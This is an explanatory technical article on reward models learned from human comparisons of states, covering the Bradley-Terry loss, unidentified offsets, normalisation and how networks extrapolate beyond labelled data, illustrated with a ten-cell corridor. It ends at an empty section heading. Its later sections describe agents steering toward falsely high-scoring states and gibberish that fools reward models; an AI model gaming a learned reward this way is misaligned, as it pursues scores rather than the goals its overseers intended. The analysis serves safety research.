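# Reward models learned from human comparisons of states, and how they behave on states no annotator saw

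## Learning a reward from comparisons of states

Reward learning from comparisons is a machine learning technique for training an agent (a robot controller, a game-playing program, a chatbot) towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People look at pairs of situations and pick the better one in each. A neural network learns from these choices to give situations a numerical score, and the agent then learns behaviour that scores well. The technique suits tasks where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the technique up to modern neural networks, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer can write a function of the robot's sensor readings that roughly tracks the task, but the robot may well score highly on that function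 without making acceptable scrambled eggs.

Annotators compare only the states sampled for them, but the agent can reach other states. The reward network scores those states too, and the training procedure treats all the scores the same way.

### States, policies and the training loop

A *state* is a full description, or an image, of the agent's situation at one moment. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) describe the state of a simulated robot arm with 23 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, a laptop, a stove and a person, and how full the cup in the gripper is. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action in each state. The action leads to a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase total reward.

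The standard formal version is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A run that earns rewards R₀, R₁, R₂, … has the return R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

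Ordinarily a programmer supplies the reward function. When nobody can, comparisons supply it, in a loop:

1. Run the current policy and sample states from the places it reaches.
2. Show annotators pairs of these states and record which one they prefer.
3. Fit a neural network, the reward model, to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the network's score as the reward.
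5. Go back to step 1.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time and used short video clips instead of single states. Their contractors took three to five seconds per query on average, and with 700 answers, simulated robots came close to the performance they reached with the programmed reward. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) uses the same loop on single states as a baseline. Step 4 is partly optional, since some methods use the comparisons only to choose where the agent should explore.

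The *learned reward* is the score that step 3 produces. The *true reward* is the score that would follow from the annotators' intentions. It is known only in tests where an experimenter picks a reward and hides it from the learner. The *labelled region* is the part of the state space that the compared states came from.

### From comparisons to scores

Step 3 needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things by paired comparison. Each state has a positive strength, and the chance that an annotator prefers s₁ to s₂ is the strength of s₁ divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as e raised to the power r(s), divide top and bottom by the strength of s₁, and the formula becomes

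P(s₁ preferred to s₂) = σ(r(s₁) − r(s₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Lambert works through the algebra in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the language-model version of the technique. The log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each state has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The probability that the higher-reward state is preferred rises to about 0.73 with a gap of 1, 0.88 with a gap of 2, and 0.98 with a gap of 4. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players predicting who will win.

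Fitting the network means choosing r so that the observed choices come out as likely as possible. With y = 1 when the annotator preferred s₁ and y = 0 when the annotator preferred s₂, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [ y log P(s₁ preferred to s₂) + (1 − y) log P(s₂ preferred to s₁) ],

with the sum running over all compared pairs. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also let people call two states equivalent, which enters the formula as y = 0.5. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and that is a fair summary. Each comparison pushes the preferred state's score up and the other one's down. The push is strong when the model had the pair the wrong way round and nearly vanishes when the model already had it right with confidence.

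Annotators make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, even when the gap in reward is so large that under the plain formula a mistake would be almost impossible. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and keeps one careless answer from dominating the loss.

A neural network computes every score from the same weights, so an update that moves the scores of two compared states apart also shifts the scores of states nobody compared. Zhao describes the scores of uncompared states as "learned rather than observed".

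### Single states and short clips

Much of the published work compares clips of behaviour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds of play, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The formula is the same except that the sum of the rewards over the clip replaces r(s).

Annotators can convey less by comparing states than by comparing clips. A still image shows where things are but not their speed or direction, so a frame of a robot upside down in mid-air could come from a backflip or a fall. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons of clips, which took less than an hour of human time. It is hard to see how stills alone could have done this.

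*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for comparing single states because one frame can be easier to collect than a full video and gives a richer training signal. However, Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips of a second or two nearly as fast as single states, and that on the robotics tasks single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. On this evidence, single states have an advantage over whole trajectories, but most of that advantage disappears against short clips.

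A label on a 25-step clip gives information about the clip's total reward, but not about which steps earned it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge by the sum at all. In one clip they describe, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before the crash. In another, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first clip because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, but most people would presumably choose the second. Knox and colleagues propose that annotators judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. In a grid-world delivery task, this assumption predicted human choices better than the sum of rewards did.

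An annotator comparing still images may also be judging what will happen next. If an annotator marks down an image of a car because it is about to crash, a network trained on such labels learns something closer to a forecast of future reward than to the reward of the present moment. Knox and colleagues prove that, under the usual model in which preferences depend on summed reward, comparisons of single steps cannot reveal the discount rate γ, so whoever trains the agent has to choose it without help from the labels.

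### A corridor with ten cells

A corridor with cells numbered 0 to 9 is a toy case small enough to check by hand. The agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is, and every episode lasts the same number of steps. The true reward of cell s is s up to cell 5 and 10 − s after it, so the best policy in a long episode is to walk to cell 5 and stay there. Annotators compare only cells 0 to 4.

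| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Compared | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Centred score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, they prefer cell 4 to cell 0 about 98 times in 100. Neighbouring labelled cells differ in reward by only 1, so annotators prefer the higher one with probability σ(1), about 0.73. Because roughly 27 in 100 choices between neighbours go the wrong way, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.58 on a neighbouring pair, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every cell the same score.

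The annotators' wrong choices help keep the scores finite. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, start from Lester Ford's 1957 condition that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. An item that never loses gets an infinite score. If the corridor's annotators never erred, cell 4 would win every time, and raising its score would always improve the fit. A penalty on large weights, which Christiano and colleagues used, keeps the scores finite, but the size of the gaps between them then depends on the penalty as much as on the annotators. If annotators compare a neighbouring pair ten times, the chance that they make no wrong choice is about 4 per cent.

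### What the labels leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. In the corridor, the scores 0 to 4, 100 to 104 and −2 to 2 fit equally well.

In episodes of fixed length, this free constant adds the same amount to the total reward of every run, so it does not change the ranking of policies. Knox and colleagues show that it can change the ranking when episodes can end early. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy heads for the goal. If 2 is added to every reward, each step gives +1, and the best policy avoids the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot distinguish these two rewards. Christiano and colleagues changed their environments so that the agent never encountered an early ending.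 They said this was because such endings leak information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the free constant partly explains why fixed-length episodes became common practice.

Labels can in principle fix the scale of the reward only if they are noisy, because the gap between two scores corresponds to how often annotators agree. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives −10 half the time and a prize the other half. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet an annotator who never errs ranks the three outcomes identically in both cases. Bradley-Terry noise would distinguish the cases in theory, since the annotator would pick the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. A dataset of a few thousand labels is too small to detect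 this difference unless it also contains outcomes in between.

A bigger problem arises when no comparison connects one set of states with another. Bong and Rinaldo treat the data as a graph, with a line between any two items that someone has compared. If the graph falls into separate pieces, more comparisons within the pieces cannot determine how an item in one ranks against an item in another, because adding a constant to every score in one piece leaves the predictions for those comparisons unchanged. Suppose the corridor's annotators had also compared cells 7, 8 and 9 among themselves. Their labels would put cell 7 one point above cell 8 and cell 8 one point above cell 9, but would not determine whether cell 7's reward is 3, −50 or 13. If it were 13, the agent would walk past cell 5 and settle in cell 7, and the model would still predict every label correctly.

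The same ambiguity arises in reward models for language models. Annotators typically compare answers to the same prompt, so every prompt is a separate piece, and Zhao proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. This is mostly harmless because a language model does not choose its prompt and only has to rank answers to it. The corridor agent, however, can walk from one piece to the other, and the unknown offset between them determines whether it does.

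Each of cells 5 to 9 is a piece of size one, because nobody compared it with any other state. A learned reward that keeps rising to 9 fits the labels perfectly but sends the agent to the far end, where the true reward is 1. Another that stays at 4 from cell 4 onwards fits just as well and gives the agent no reason to prefer cell 5 to cell 9.

Skalse and colleagues call a reward function *partially identifiable* when several candidates fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. By their test, this ambiguity matters only if the candidates lead to different outcomes in the task at hand. In the corridor, the free constant doesn't change the outcome, but the rewards assigned to the unlabelled cells can. If a wall separated cells 4 and 5 and the agent started on the labelled side, those rewards wouldn't matter either, because a reward on a transition that can never happen has no effect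 on what the agent should do.

The usual fix sets only the constant and the scale of the scores. Statisticians set the constant by convention; Bong and Rinaldo make the scores sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that, under Ford's condition, the fit is unique for a whole family of such conventions, including one that sets a single reference item's score to zero, so any of them can be used. Reward modellers do much the same by normalising the reward. Every 100,000 steps, Ibarz and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned reward to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They chose 0.05 by trial because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards.

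In the corridor, subtracting the mean of 2 turns the scores 0 to 4 into −2 to 2. Their standard deviation is about 1.41, so full normalization would shrink them to between −0.07 and 0.07. The unshrunk values are easier to read and rank the cells identically. Either way, a score of zero means "as good as the average labelled state". That average excludes cells 5 to 9, but the network's outputs for them are shifted and scaled in the same way. Because the same shift applies to every state, it does not remove an unknown offset between groups of states that no comparisons link.

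### What counts as outside

People use "outside the data" to describe quite different situations. One is that the agent has never visited a state. Annotators only compare states that the policy visits, so a policy that explores badly gives them little that is useful to compare. Ibarz and colleagues name this problem as one of the two main weaknesses of learning from preferences. In two of their nine Atari games, learning from preferences without human demonstrations produced no progress.

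Nearly all the states an agent visits go unlabelled. Christiano and colleagues collected judgements on less than 1 per cent of their agents' interactions. The fullest schedule in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues had 6,800 labels over 50 million steps. Each label compares two 25-step clips, so the labels cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7 per cent. Many unlabelled states look much like labelled ones, and a reward model is meant to estimate the reward in these. The risk is behaviour that appeared after the last batch of labels and resembles none of the labelled clips.

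New combinations of familiar features are harder to spot. In one of the environments that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built, a robot arm carries a cup past a stove and a laptop, and the stove's heat and the cup's fullness both vary. Annotators might compare full cups far from the laptop with empty cups right beside it, but never see a full cup beside it. Each feature of that unseen state is well within the range they saw, yet it is the state a person would most want the robot to avoid. The corridor cannot reproduce this case because its state is a single number. Its cells 5 to 9 can represent either unvisited places or visited places without labels, depending on how far the agent has walked.

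*Ensemble disagreement* is a common measure of how weakly the labels constrain a state's score. It is the spread among the scores that several reward models give the same state after training on the same comparisons. Christiano and colleagues by default trained three models, each on a different resample of the labels. They normalised each model's scores before averaging them because each model has its own free constant.

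For policies, the corresponding measure is *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) over the actions a that a policy π takes. It is zero when π matches the reference policy π_ref and large when π often takes actions that π_ref rarely takes. In language-model training, as Zhao describes it, the policy maximises the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

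## The view that the learned reward flattens far from the data

The labels in the corridor do not determine the scores of cells 5 to 9, but a trained network still outputs a number for each of them. On one view, the learned reward settles on a nearly constant value, a *plateau*, as states become less like those in the labelled region. An agent far from the data would then get no guidance from the reward, but it would not find a false peak there either.

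The usual expectation is less specific than flattening. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for the technique, aims for a reward model that is accurate on states the agent has never visited, but acknowledges that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on. Meaningless predictions can vary wildly or stay flat, and the difference matters a great deal for an agent that seeks high scores.

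Neural networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tend towards a constant output as their inputs become unfamiliar. There is good experimental evidence for this tendency. People who think the learned reward flattens far from the data infer that a reward model that scores camera images should do the same, since it is such a network, but the constant is a problem for this inference.

### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

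Machine learning researchers have generally expected networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and to be confidently wrong. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that the errors follow a pattern. Their hypothesis is that predictions revert to the *optimal constant solution*, the best single answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input. For a loss L and training labels y₁, …, y_N, it is the value f that minimises

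(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ).

A network that estimates people's ages from photographs would, on this hypothesis, answer with roughly the average age in its training set when the picture looks like nothing it was trained on. The best constant depends on the loss:

| Loss | Network's output | Best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | The share of each class in the training labels |
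| Mean squared error | A number | The mean label |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean and a spread | The mean and spread of the labels |

Kang and colleagues trained networks with these three losses on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on shifted versions of the same tasks. Some networks were trained on photographs of objects and tested on sketches. Others were trained on product photographs of furniture and tested on clip art, or trained on data from skin-lesion patients in one country and tested on data from patients in another. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as noise or blur.

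The researchers measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The shift score is the average probability that this classifier gave to the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured how far the network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution, using KL divergence for two of the losses and squared distance for the third. This distance fell as the shift score rose, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

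In networks that predict both a mean and a spread, the predicted spread grew as inputs moved further from the training data. Reversion to the best constant prediction would produce this growth, because the spread of all the labels is usually much larger than the uncertainty about any one familiar input. The growth is also evidence against the simpler explanation that outputs just shrink towards zero on unfamiliar inputs.

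The evidence from the Amazon review dataset is weaker than the rest because Kang and colleagues amplified the shift by keeping only the test reviews the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident on texts they misclassify, so this selection alone would push the predictions towards the constant. The shift score is also imperfect, as they acknowledge: a test set containing only one familiar type of training image would get a high score, even though the network would perform well on it.

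### Why unfamiliar inputs lose their signal

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector of biases and applies a nonlinear function. Training shapes the weights to respond to the directions in which training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights produces a smaller vector.

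For example, a unit with weights (3, 0) and a bias of 0.5 produces 6.5 from a familiar input with features (2, 0.1). From an equally large but unfamiliar input with features (0.1, 2), it produces 0.8, of which 0.5 is the bias. After several such layers, the input has little effect on the output, which is determined mostly by the biases.

Kang and colleagues checked this in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the product of weights and features shrank in the later layers, and shrank more with depth. The share of the features that lay along the weights' main directions also fell. They calculated that if the features at a late layer were zero, leaving only the biases, a network's output would have been close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends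 in its features.

They also prove a version of the result for deep two-class networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training drives each weight matrix towards rank one, so that it responds to essentially a single direction. If an unfamiliar input's representation has little component in that direction at even one layer, the final output is small. If a bias is added at the end, its learned value depends on the labels of the hardest training examples, and it approximates the best constant when those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

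The proof assumes inputs of bounded size, so it does not cover inputs that grow without limit, along which a ReLU network's output typically grows linearly. It also assumes that the network fits every training label. This assumption suits human preferences poorly, because the network could fit the annotators' wrong choices only by memorising them.

### Inputs that do not revert

The hypothesis concerns high-dimensional inputs, but Kang and colleagues do not specify how many dimensions count as high. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, while the state of the simulated robot arm used by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues contains 23. Flattening is therefore much more plausible in reward models that work from images than in those that work from a short list of positions and angles.

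There are exceptions even among images. When Kang and colleagues perturbed digits with an adversarial method, which computes small changes to mislead the network, the network's outputs moved away from the best constant and its internal features grew instead of shrinking. This matters for reward models because reinforcement learning also selects inputs by their effect on the network's output.

Reversion can also fail without a deliberate search for exceptions. A network trained to predict age from faces reverted to the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the images, but not when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture. The predicted age rose as they added more noise. They suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. A cleaning robot's reward model could fail in the same way if it had learned to score bright surfaces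 as clean and then received an image full of glare. Whether an unfamiliar state falls on the plateau thus depends on what makes it unfamiliar, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when reversion occurs.

### Comparisons do not fix the level of the plateau

One of their experiments comes close to reward modelling. A network predicted the reward for each choice from a photograph: +1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Any fixed class is right one time in ten, so the best constant prediction for each class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As noise took the photographs further from the training data, the predicted rewards for the classes fell towards −3.5 and the agent abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data almost never abstained.

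The plateau was safe there because the network had learned from reward values. Squared error penalises predictions that are too high or too low, so it determines the best constant. Comparisons do not supply reward values. The following argument is derived from the Bradley-Terry loss and is not a published experimental result.

A reward model that gives every state the same score has a loss of log 2 on every pair, whatever that score is. Every constant is therefore equally optimal, so "reversion to the optimal constant" does not determine which value the learned reward will approach far from the data.

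Classifiers have a similar freedom, since adding the same number to the raw output for every class doesn't change the predicted probabilities. This is harmless in a classifier because the user sees only those probabilities, but a reward model passes its raw score to the agent. If two unfamiliar states both lie on the plateau, the model predicts a 50:50 preference between them whatever the plateau's level, but that level determines whether the model ranks them above or below a labelled state.

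The network's last layer shows how the pull towards a particular level disappears. Write the learned reward as

r(s) = w · φ(s) + b,

where φ(s) is the vector of features at the last hidden layer, w the final weights and b the final bias. In a comparison,

r(s₁) − r(s₂) = w · (φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)).

The output bias, b, cancels when two states' scores are compared, so its gradient is exactly zero and the labels do not affect it. If the features of unfamiliar states shrink to nothing, the score tends to b. This bias keeps its initial value, except that weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, may shrink it. The shrinkage can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, plain gradient descent multiplies b by 0.99999 at each step and leaves about 90 per cent of it after 10,000 steps.

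If the signal vanishes in an earlier layer, biases from that layer onwards also contribute to the plateau. These biases receive gradients because they can affect two states differently. But the gradients correct differences in reward between states, and the loss sets no target for the resulting constant. A raw plateau near zero therefore comes from small initial biases and weight decay, not from the annotators' comparisons.

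Developers often choose a comparison loss because it doesn't fix absolute reward values. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which describes a robot reward model built on pretrained image features, adopts a pairwise logistic loss partly to avoid predicting "potentially irrelevant absolute reward values". These values are irrelevant for ordering familiar states, but they can matter when the agent has to choose between a familiar state and an unfamiliar one.

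### Where normalisation puts the plateau

Normalisation sets the mean score of the labelled states to zero. If their raw scores have mean m and standard deviation d, a raw plateau p becomes (p − m) / d, which is zero only if p equals m.

Suppose the raw plateau is 0 and the labelled scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the labelled mean is 3, the normalised plateau is (0 − 3) / 2 = −1.5, well below the average labelled state. If the mean is −1, the normalised plateau is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, above the average. If the labelled scores have a bell-shaped distribution, the low plateau would rank below about 93 per cent of the labelled states, and the high one above about 69 per cent. With the standard deviation of 0.05 that Ibarz and colleagues used in Atari, the plateaus would give rewards of −0.075 and +0.025 per step.

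Changing the final bias does not help, because it moves the plateau and the labelled mean by the same amount. The gap between them depends on w · φ averaged over the labelled states, which is the part of the average score that comes from features.

Whether the plateau lies above or below most labelled scores probably depends on the kind of task. Each comparison moves w towards the features of the preferred state and away from those of the rejected one. If the main feature responds to progress, such as how far a drawer is open, preferred states have more of it. Labelled scores are then mostly above b, and a state that triggers no features scores about the same as a closed drawer. If the main feature responds to something bad, such as a cup near a laptop, labelled scores are mostly below b, and a state that triggers no features scores about as well as one with the cup safely far away. A reward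 learned mainly from things to avoid would therefore have its plateau near the top of its range. Real networks have many features, so this is at most a tendency, but a reward that flattens far from the data is not necessarily cautious.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) passed the learned score for Atari games through a sigmoid before giving it to the agent. A plateau at a raw score of 0 then gives a reward of 0.5 per step, compared with 0.95 for a state that scores 3 and 0.27 for one that scores −1. Adding an arbitrary constant of 5 to every raw score would leave the model fitting the labels equally well, but the three rewards would become 0.993, 0.9997 and 0.982, almost erasing the differences between states.

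Reward models trained on the same comparisons can also flatten to different values far from the data. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes giving the agent a bonus for states on which such models disagree, treating disagreement as a sign of novelty. If the models all flattened to the same constant, they would agree most where they had the least data. Comparisons don't determine that constant, so some disagreement may remain far from the data, but part of it would then reflect arbitrary offsets between the models.

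Training data that includes unfamiliar examples can set the level at which the learned reward flattens. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained language-model reward models to label answers as correct (1) or incorrect (0). Some training questions required facts the underlying model had not learned. When all the answers to those questions were correct, the reward model's predictions on other unfamiliar questions drifted towards 1, and when all were incorrect, they drifted towards 0. Half the answers to familiar questions were correct in both cases, so the level came from the unfamiliar examples and not from the overall average.

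These were absolute labels, not comparisons, and the "unfamiliar" inputs were normal-looking questions on obscure subjects. Still, the result suggests that, when a reward model is learned from comparisons, it would help to have annotators compare some strange states with ordinary ones. The plateau's level relative to the labelled region would then reflect human judgments, at least for states that are strange in a similar way.

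### Gaussian processes flatten by design

Flattening follows from the mathematics of one family of reward models, those based on *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated, and its prior mean, usually zero, is the function's expected value before any data arrive.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, fit such a reward to comparisons of whole trajectories, each described by a few features. A simulated driving task, for example, uses the distance to the other car, the speed, the heading and the distance to the lane centre. Their kernel is based on exp(−θ × squared distance), where θ controls how quickly the correlation fades. The predicted reward at a new point is

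k*ᵀ K⁻¹ f,

where f holds the fitted rewards at the compared points, K the kernel values among those points and k* the kernel values between them and the new point. Far from the data every entry of k* approaches zero, and so does the prediction. The variance meanwhile returns to its prior value, so the model can distinguish a point that it expects to be average from one about which it has no information. A single network's plateau offers no such distinction.

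With a plain kernel of this type, the prior also determines the free constant. The best fit uses the constant with the highest prior probability, which makes a weighted average of the labelled rewards equal to zero. The plateau is therefore near the average labelled reward without any later normalisation.

Bıyık and colleagues handle the constant differently, by choosing an arbitrary reference point and modifying the kernel so that the reward there is exactly 0. They write that this introduces no assumption, which is true for preferences. Combined with a zero-mean prior, however, it makes the expected reward of unfamiliar points equal to that of the reference. If the reference is a poor trajectory, for example, the model predicts that unfamiliar trajectories will be equally poor.

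Their user study shows the advantage of a reward that can fall after it rises. Ten people taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf, with shot speed and angle as the only features. A reward that is linear in speed and angle keeps rising in one direction, so its best shot always lies near a corner of the robot's range, even if the person's favourite target is in the middle. After 15 comparisons per method, people rated the robot's best shot 6.9 out of 9 on average with the Gaussian-process reward and 3.4 with the linear one. This is evidence about fitting rewards within the range of possible shots, not about states outside it.

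Gaussian processes require too much computation when inputs have many dimensions, so they suit problems with few features. The outputs of neural networks seem to flatten far from the data mainly when inputs are high-dimensional. If a robot has a few dozen state variables and a neural reward model, the mathematical guarantee for Gaussian processes doesn't apply, and little of the experimental evidence on networks does.

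### A flat fit in the corridor

The corridor's state is a single number, so the findings on image networks do not apply to it, but a Gaussian process can produce a fit that flattens far from the data. The one used here is fitted to the centred scores of cells 0 to 4 with the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance in cells. The bottom row shows its predictions, rounded to one decimal. The true rewards are shifted down by 2 to put both rows on the same scale.

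| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, centred | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat fit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward is highest at cell 4, next to the true optimum. It is too low at cells 5, 6 and 7, correct by luck at cell 8, and too high by 1 at cell 9. Its plateau has the same score as cell 2, the average labelled cell.

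That last feature comes from the centring. If the reference point were cell 0, cells 7 to 9 would settle at its score of −2, and if it were cell 4, they would settle at 2 and tie with the best labelled cell. All these versions make the same predictions about the annotators' choices among cells 0 to 4.

### Evidence from reward models themselves

No published control experiment appears to have measured the value at which a comparison-trained reward levels off as states get further from the labelled data. The claim that learned rewards flatten far from the data is therefore inferred from results on classifiers. To test it directly, researchers could freeze the reward model from each of several training runs, apply it to states with increasingly high shift scores, and report the mean and spread of its rewards relative to those on the labelled states.

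The nearest existing measurement comes from Brown and colleagues, who trained reward networks with a Bradley-Terry loss on ranked recordings of mediocre play, then scored recordings much better than any in the training set. If the learned reward had flattened immediately outside the data, predicted returns should have levelled off while true returns kept rising. The predictions kept tracking the true returns in five of eight Atari games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, but did so less well in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In tests on three simulated robots, the correlation was noticeably weaker for the four-legged Ant than for the other two.

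Some of the rise in Atari could come from longer episodes. Brown and colleagues add up the reward over all the states in a recording, so even a constant positive reward would give a higher total to a player who survives longer. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Episode length is a weaker explanation for the robots, whose demonstrations all lasted 1,000 steps. The robot results suggest that a learned reward can keep rising for some distance beyond the data, at least in the direction of better performance. They do not show what happens further out. Brown and colleagues also rescaled the predictions to the range of the true returns, so their plots would not show the raw level of a plateau.

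Tests of newer robot reward models have the same gap. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general-purpose reward model partly on comparisons of trajectories, and reports how well the model ranks unfamiliar trajectories and separates successes from failures. A completely flat reward could do neither, so such tests can show that the reward has not yet flattened over a set of states. But they compare unfamiliar trajectories only with each other, not with familiar ones.

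Reward models for language models allow a cruder test, because researchers can feed them random text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that strings of random tokens (the word fragments that such models process) scored −3.4 on average, against +17.5 for good reference answers, and that eight random strings for the same prompt typically scored within two points of one another. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) scored 30,000 random strings with another reward model in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and found that the scores varied, forming a single hump with a slight skew towards high values.

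A narrow band of scores for random text, far below the scores for good answers, fits the idea of a low plateau. But random text is a bad answer, so a model that judged it correctly would also score it low. Long random strings resemble one another statistically, so even a reward model that does not flatten would probably give them similar scores.

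## The view that the learned reward errs upward and the agent finds the error

People who worry about false peaks expect the learned reward to be too high somewhere outside the labelled region, and expect reinforcement learning to take the agent there. One reachable state with a false high score is enough, even if the reward isn't too high on average, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores best. They base this on mathematical results about how common networks extrapolate, and on experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which agents reached such states.

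### Straight lines beyond the data

Many reward networks use ReLU units, or the leaky variant, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Each unit computes a function with two straight pieces, and a network of such units computes a function with many. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, work out what follows far from the data. The network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear, plus a constant, in each one. If x is any input and α a growing number, the point αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. For a reward network, this means that from then on

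r(αx) = α (v · x) + a,

where v and a are the weights and the constant of that outermost region. Unless v · x happens to be zero, the score heads towards plus or minus infinity.

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100 per cent as the input moves farther away in almost every direction. The analogous result for a reward model is that its predicted preference between a labelled state and an increasingly distant one approaches certainty, in favour of either state.

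A ReLU network's linear extrapolation matters in practice only if it begins near the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that it often does. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in those predictions. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratics, cosines and square roots, but did well on linear functions.

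Xu and colleagues also prove that the slope converges at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance along a ray from the origin. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error, not the Bradley-Terry loss. But the argument about regions depends only on the architecture, so a ReLU reward model trained on comparisons must also eventually become linear along each ray. The distance at which this happens has to be measured.

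A reward network whose last hidden layer consists of tanh units has a maximum output, because tanh levels off at −1 and 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that putting a Gaussian distribution over a classifier's weights limits its confidence far from the data to a level short of certainty. This would make a reward model's predictions less confident, but the average score could still rise with distance from the data, and an agent trained on that average would still seek out the higher scores.

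The result applies best to inputs such as positions and speeds, which can go well beyond their range in the data. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because a pixel can't exceed its maximum brightness. Straight-line growth is therefore most plausible for robots whose state is a short list of physical quantities, which is also where the evidence for reversion to a constant is weakest.

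### A linear fit in the corridor

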